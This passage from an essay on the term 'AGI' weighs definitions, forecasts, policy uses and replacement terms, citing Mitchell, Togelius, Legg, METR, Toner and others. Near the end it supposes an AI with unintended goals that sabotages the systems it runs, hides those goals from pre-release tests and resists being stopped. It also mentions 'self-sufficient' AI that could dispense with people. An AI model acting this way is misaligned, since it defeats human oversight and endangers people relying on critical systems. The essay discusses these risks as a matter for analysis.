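These problems are real, but some of the examples suggest that the term "AGI" isn't to blame. The neglect of deep learning began long before most researchers had heard the term, and the claim about imagination relied only on an ordinary English word. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues say that talk of AGI makes the traps worse, but they don't compare research that uses the term with research that avoids it. A field that dropped "AGI" but kept pursuing benchmark scores could fall into most of the same traps.

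They recommend many specific goals instead of one, a more even distribution of computing power among them, and a larger role for other disciplines and for the communities that AI affects. They also consider whether the field could keep AGI and define it better. They can't rule this out, and they credit *Levels of AGI* with separating disagreements that earlier definitions had mixed together. But they think "intelligence" and "generality" will encourage unscientific thinking however carefully researchers define them. If the field does want one overarching goal, they propose supporting and benefiting human beings. People disagree about what benefits human beings at least as much as they disagree about AGI, so this goal would also have to guide researchers without an agreed definition. Goertzel's workshop suggests that a vague goal can guide a group of people who have chosen it, but that is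 a much weaker reason for everyone else to adopt the same goal.

### Forecasts

Forecasters need a fixed definition, and the definition of AGI has changed. In 1970, *Life* magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as expecting, within three to eight years, a machine about as intelligent as an average person, which could joke, quarrel, understand Shakespeare and grease a car (Mitchell, 2024). Researchers then found that beating people at chess was far easier than building a robot to fold laundry, and they narrowed the definition to "cognitive tasks". A machine could meet today's definition and still fail Minsky's, which included physical tasks.

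Mitchell also describes a deeper disagreement between AI researchers and cognitive scientists about what intelligence is. AI researchers often picture it as an agent's skill at maximising a reward or reaching a goal. Most cognitive scientists, she writes, would say that it cannot be measured on a single scale or increased at will, and many doubt that its "cognitive" part can exist apart from a body and a social life. If they are right, "human level" may not be a point that a machine reaches on a particular date. Mitchell does not ask people to drop the term. She expects long-term scientific research, rather than lawsuits or arguments in the media, to settle what it means.

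The computer scientist Julian Togelius, who had already written a short book called *Artificial General Intelligence*, argues in *Stop talking about AGI, it's lazy and misleading* (Togelius, 2025) that nobody can define the concept usefully. He says AGI can't mean solving every possible problem because of the No Free Lunch theorem, which roughly states that no method beats the others on average across all possible problems. If it means being good at the kind of thinking people do, someone has to decide whether that includes tying shoelaces, making a carbonara or being a good friend.

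The best definition he can construct is a system that does 90% of economically important non-physical tasks. It would need only a simple prompt or a single example, and would match an average professional on speed, cost and quality. He argues that even this definition fails, because technology changes which tasks are important. Monks copied books by hand until the printing press, and computers have since taken over spellchecking. He says the definition, taken literally, implies that we have already reached AGI several times. If the list of tasks were fixed as it stood in January 2025, AGI would mean something else a year later, and if the list included every task that will ever become important, nobody could finish the test.

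Togelius is right about the endless list, but his other two objections are weaker. The printing press didn't do 90% of the work of its time, and AGI is supposed to be one system, not centuries of separate inventions. A list of tasks fixed at one date can still be useful. Statisticians measure inflation with a fixed basket of goods that they update from time to time. Similarly, a forecast that one system will do 90% of the tasks on the 2025 list by 2030 would be testable if the forecaster published the list.

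Legg's forecast comes fairly close to this. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reports that by "minimal AGI" he means an agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. "Full AGI" would cover the whole range of human thought, including creating new scientific theories and symphonies, and he expects it three to six years after minimal AGI. To test for minimal AGI, he would first check that the system matches typical human performance on every task in a large collection. It would then fail if a team, given a month or two and access to its inner workings, found any cognitive task that people can typically do and it can't.

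This forecast is clear mainly because it specifies "minimal" AGI and a test for it. METR's *AGI*, a briefing from a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, uses the term for a system that automates the vast majority of non-physical work at an expert level, including complex projects lasting months. That is a much higher bar than Legg's minimal AGI. One forecaster could give 2028 for Legg's version and another 2034 for METR's without disagreeing. A definition doesn't remove every problem, since researchers' dates for HLMI moved by decades depending on how the question was worded, but nobody can check a forecast that lacks one.

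### Rules and warnings

The term has worked worst when rules depend on it. OpenAI and Microsoft spent years negotiating over a clause about AGI before they removed it. AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone*, published when OpenAI released its o3 model in 2025, argues that agreeing on a definition wouldn't help, because nothing changes suddenly when a system meets it. It concludes that a company's declaration that it had built AGI would not be "an actionable event" for businesses, policymakers or anyone else. Microsoft was a partial exception, because it could still have lost access to OpenAI's technology after such a declaration. But this only slightly weakens the argument, since the declaration would have mattered only because the two companies had agreed that it should.

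Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, argue that the term's vagueness helps the people who promote it. They call AGI "a vague signifier" for a technology that will somehow bring endless abundance, and say technology executives use it to avoid accountability while they collect private and public money. They cite Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, who said we shouldn't worry about AI's carbon emissions because AGI would solve climate change. They also say that promises of AGI helped motivate the ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI that the US House of Representatives passed in 2025.

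Hanna and Bender advise asking anyone who promises or threatens AGI which social or political problems they are "papering over". That is a good question, but it applies equally well to other terms. Hanna and Bender observe that "AI" once evoked the same awe, until marketers overused it. If so, a replacement for "AGI" would probably lose its force too, and companies have already begun to prefer "superintelligence". Critics also need some name for what they are criticising. It would be more effective to ask Schmidt which system he means, by what date, and how much it would reduce emissions, because his claim could then be shown to be wrong.

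Keller (2024), in *Beyond the Buzz*, points out that companies define most of the vocabulary of AI, and that these words then turn up in congressional hearings, where they may mean something quite different to the public than to researchers. Legislators can avoid this problem by writing laws that name something officials can check. The pause that Sanders and Casar proposed would begin at 10²⁵ training operations, which a company can calculate. This threshold is easy to apply, but it measures the computation used to train a system rather than what the system can do, so it could miss a dangerous system trained with less.

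Using "AGI" in a warning suggests that the danger begins at a single moment. *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts?*, a guide on the Effective Altruism Forum from the second half of 2023, quotes an AI policy expert who is wary of language implying an identifiable threshold, such as AGI, at which the risks suddenly become catastrophic. The expert prefers to talk about "risks from increasingly advanced AI systems". This concern is close to the reassurance hypothesis, since if the danger begins at AGI, earlier systems seem safe. METR avoids this implication by noting that weaker systems could cause the same harms to a lesser degree.

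Togelius worries instead that the term "AGI" frightens people. He says that to many it sounds like something that will replace them, and that a threat is a bad way to start an honest discussion. This is his impression, and the people who told the AIMS survey in 2023 that AGI was two years away may have had something much milder in mind. In Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*, the computer scientist Ben Recht adds that claims of imminent AGI could hide what AI is doing to society now. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments are some evidence against this. Headlines about catastrophe did not make people less concerned about present harms, though the experiments did not isolate the effect of the word "AGI".

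### Irving's drive to the Bay Area

In 2026 Geoffrey Irving, a former OpenAI and Google DeepMind researcher, offered the best defence of a vague term when he compared AGI to the Bay Area, the region around San Francisco, as a destination for a driver. A vague destination is a good guide only from far away. Someone driving from Chicago can head west for the first two days without knowing whether she is going to Oakland or San Jose, but she needs an address once she gets close.

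Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, uses nearly the same image to argue for giving up the term. She describes AGI as a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. When AI was still far from the cloud, people could use the term and understand each other, and "general" usefully distinguished AGI from systems that could only read postcodes or filter spam. The best systems are now inside the cloud, meeting some people's definitions and falling well short of others'. She thinks the term had stopped being useful by 2022, when ChatGPT was clearly general in some sense but not at human level in most ways.

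Current AI systems seem to count as AGI under some definitions but not others. Erika Johnson, of the University of California San Diego, reports that four academics there argued in *Nature* that AGI has already arrived. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd considers a definition that requires an AI to be preferable to a human for almost any job, and says systems such as Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026, clearly don't meet it. He accepts that people can call such a system AGI if they like, but says the point of a definition is to pick out an important concept.

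So Irving's comparison justifies the term's past use but also implies that the term is becoming less useful, at least for deciding whether a particular system qualifies. A driver who enters the Bay Area is near every address in it, though, and the same isn't true of AI. As Toner points out, AI abilities are so uneven that systems may meet the various definitions many years apart. Today's models are close to meeting some definitions but may still be far from meeting one that requires learning with as little data and energy as a person. For people working on that kind of learning, "more general than this" is still a useful direction.

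Legg expects AI systems to become so capable in so many ways that people will simply call them AGI, and the word will come to mean those systems. "AGI" would then still be a useful everyday name, like "smartphone". But it would describe products people already had, so it wouldn't help anyone forecast them or warn about them.

### The replacements

The Effective Altruism Forum guide compares terms that people could use when talking to policymakers about extreme risks. It dates from when GPT-4 was the leading model, and its opinions about how audiences react are based on experience and conversation, not on surveys or experiments. The last column of the table follows the guide for the terms it covers. For the other terms, the column is an inference from the words themselves.

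| Term | What it picks out | What it leaves out | Who uses it | Likely reaction (judgement, not measurement) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI | AI that changes society as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution | What any one system can do; many narrow systems together might qualify | Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, and researchers who study extreme risks | Insiders: familiar, but experts understand it differently. Outsiders: jargon |
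| Powerful AI | Very capable systems | How capable; the speaker has to say | Dario Amodei of Anthropic | Insiders: less baggage than "AGI". Outsiders: exciting, frightening or both |
| Frontier AI | The most capable models at a given time | Older and weaker models, which can also be dangerous | AI companies, the UK government, AI governance researchers | Insiders: normal, perhaps a little friendly to industry. Outsiders: discovery, or for some people colonialism |
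| General-purpose AI | Systems that can do a wide range of tasks | Level of ability; dangerous narrow systems | Drafters of the EU's AI Act, the Future of Life Institute, think tanks | Insiders: clear, but easy to confuse with the legal term. Outsiders: less like science fiction than "AGI" |
| Task-specific thresholds, such as fully automated AI research | One ability at a stated level | Every ability and danger not on the list | Toner, for predictions of sudden change | Insiders: testable. Outsiders: concrete, if they know the task |

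None of these terms can directly replace "AGI", which refers to both breadth and level of ability. OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever, quoted in a comment on the guide, said he regretted that the company had "doubled down" on the term, because it emphasises generality above all else. GPT-3 was general, he said, but nobody felt comfortable calling it AGI, because people also wanted human-level competence. "General-purpose AI" doesn't require that competence, so it covers GPT-4 as well as any future AGI. "Frontier AI" requires neither generality nor human-level competence and depends instead on how a model compares with its competitors, so a model can lose the label overnight when a rival releases a better one, even though it is no less dangerous than before.

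"Transformative AI" is useful to someone who cares about consequences, but it doesn't help an engineer recognise the system. According to the guide, the researcher Ajeya Cotra once defined it more precisely as software that would make the world economy grow ten times faster, but this definition seems to play down other transformations, such as human extinction.

The guide's default is "advanced AI" because the term is neutral and contains no jargon, though the guide advises people to define "advanced". Legg's objection to the term still applies if the speaker cares about breadth. Toner suggests "superintelligence" for anyone who just wants to say that AI could go far beyond what we have today. That advice has become harder to follow in the United States because federal agencies now use "superintelligence" for all AI.

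Toner prefers concrete milestones. One is "self-sufficient" AI, which would no longer need people for energy or chips and could therefore dispense with them. This is a good milestone because its definition shows why it is worrying, and because an observer could check whether it had been reached, for example by seeing whether people still run the power stations. Some of her other examples are less clear. "As adaptable as humans" would restart the argument over how to measure learning, and "conscious" AI would revive Searle's argument.

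### One sentence for three readers

To rewrite the claim "AGI may arrive by 2030 and could be dangerous", a writer first has to decide what she means by "AGI" and "dangerous". Suppose that by "AGI" she means a system close to METR's definition, with Togelius's 90% in place of "the vast majority", and by "dangerous" she means that people could give it control of important systems and it could sabotage them.

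A writer addressing a machine-learning researcher could say: "By 2030, a single AI system may match the average expert on at least 90% of a published set of non-physical professional tasks, including projects that take months. If training has given it goals that its developers didn't intend, it could sabotage the systems it runs, and tests before release might not reveal those goals."

Someone briefing a legislator could replace the term with a description such as "By 2030, companies and government agencies may be able to buy an AI system that does at least 90% of professional desk work as well as the average expert, including projects that take months. If they put it in charge of payments, electricity or weapons and it acts against its instructions, officials may not be able to stop it in time."

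For newspaper readers, a writer could replace the term with a description: "By 2030, a computer program may be able to do nearly all the desk work of an accountant, a lawyer or an engineer about as well as they do, including projects that take months. If we let a program like that run the power grid and it works against us, people may not be able to stop it before it causes a blackout."

All three versions describe the same ability, threshold and harm. The version for researchers explains how to measure the ability, the one for legislators identifies who would buy and use the system, and the one for newspaper readers uses familiar jobs as examples. Toner quotes Cotra's complaint that phrases such as "cognitive tasks" and "virtually all" make people's eyes glaze over. The newspaper version is easier to read, but its "nearly all" is less exact than nine tenths.

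All three versions keep the original "may", which could mean a 5% chance or a 60% chance. The writer should give her own estimate or quote someone else's, but she can't use Legg's 50% by 2028, because his minimal AGI is a less capable machine than the one she describes.

The new sentences also cover less. METR divides the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic effects, and "could be dangerous" might have meant any of them. Someone mainly worried about biological weapons or mass unemployment needs a different second sentence. Togelius wants people to replace "AGI" with a more precise term whenever they use it in an argument, and he accepts that this will often narrow the argument.

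A researcher could still read the first version and conclude that there is no danger until a system reaches 90%. One more sentence would prevent this: "Weaker systems could do the same kind of damage on a smaller scale."
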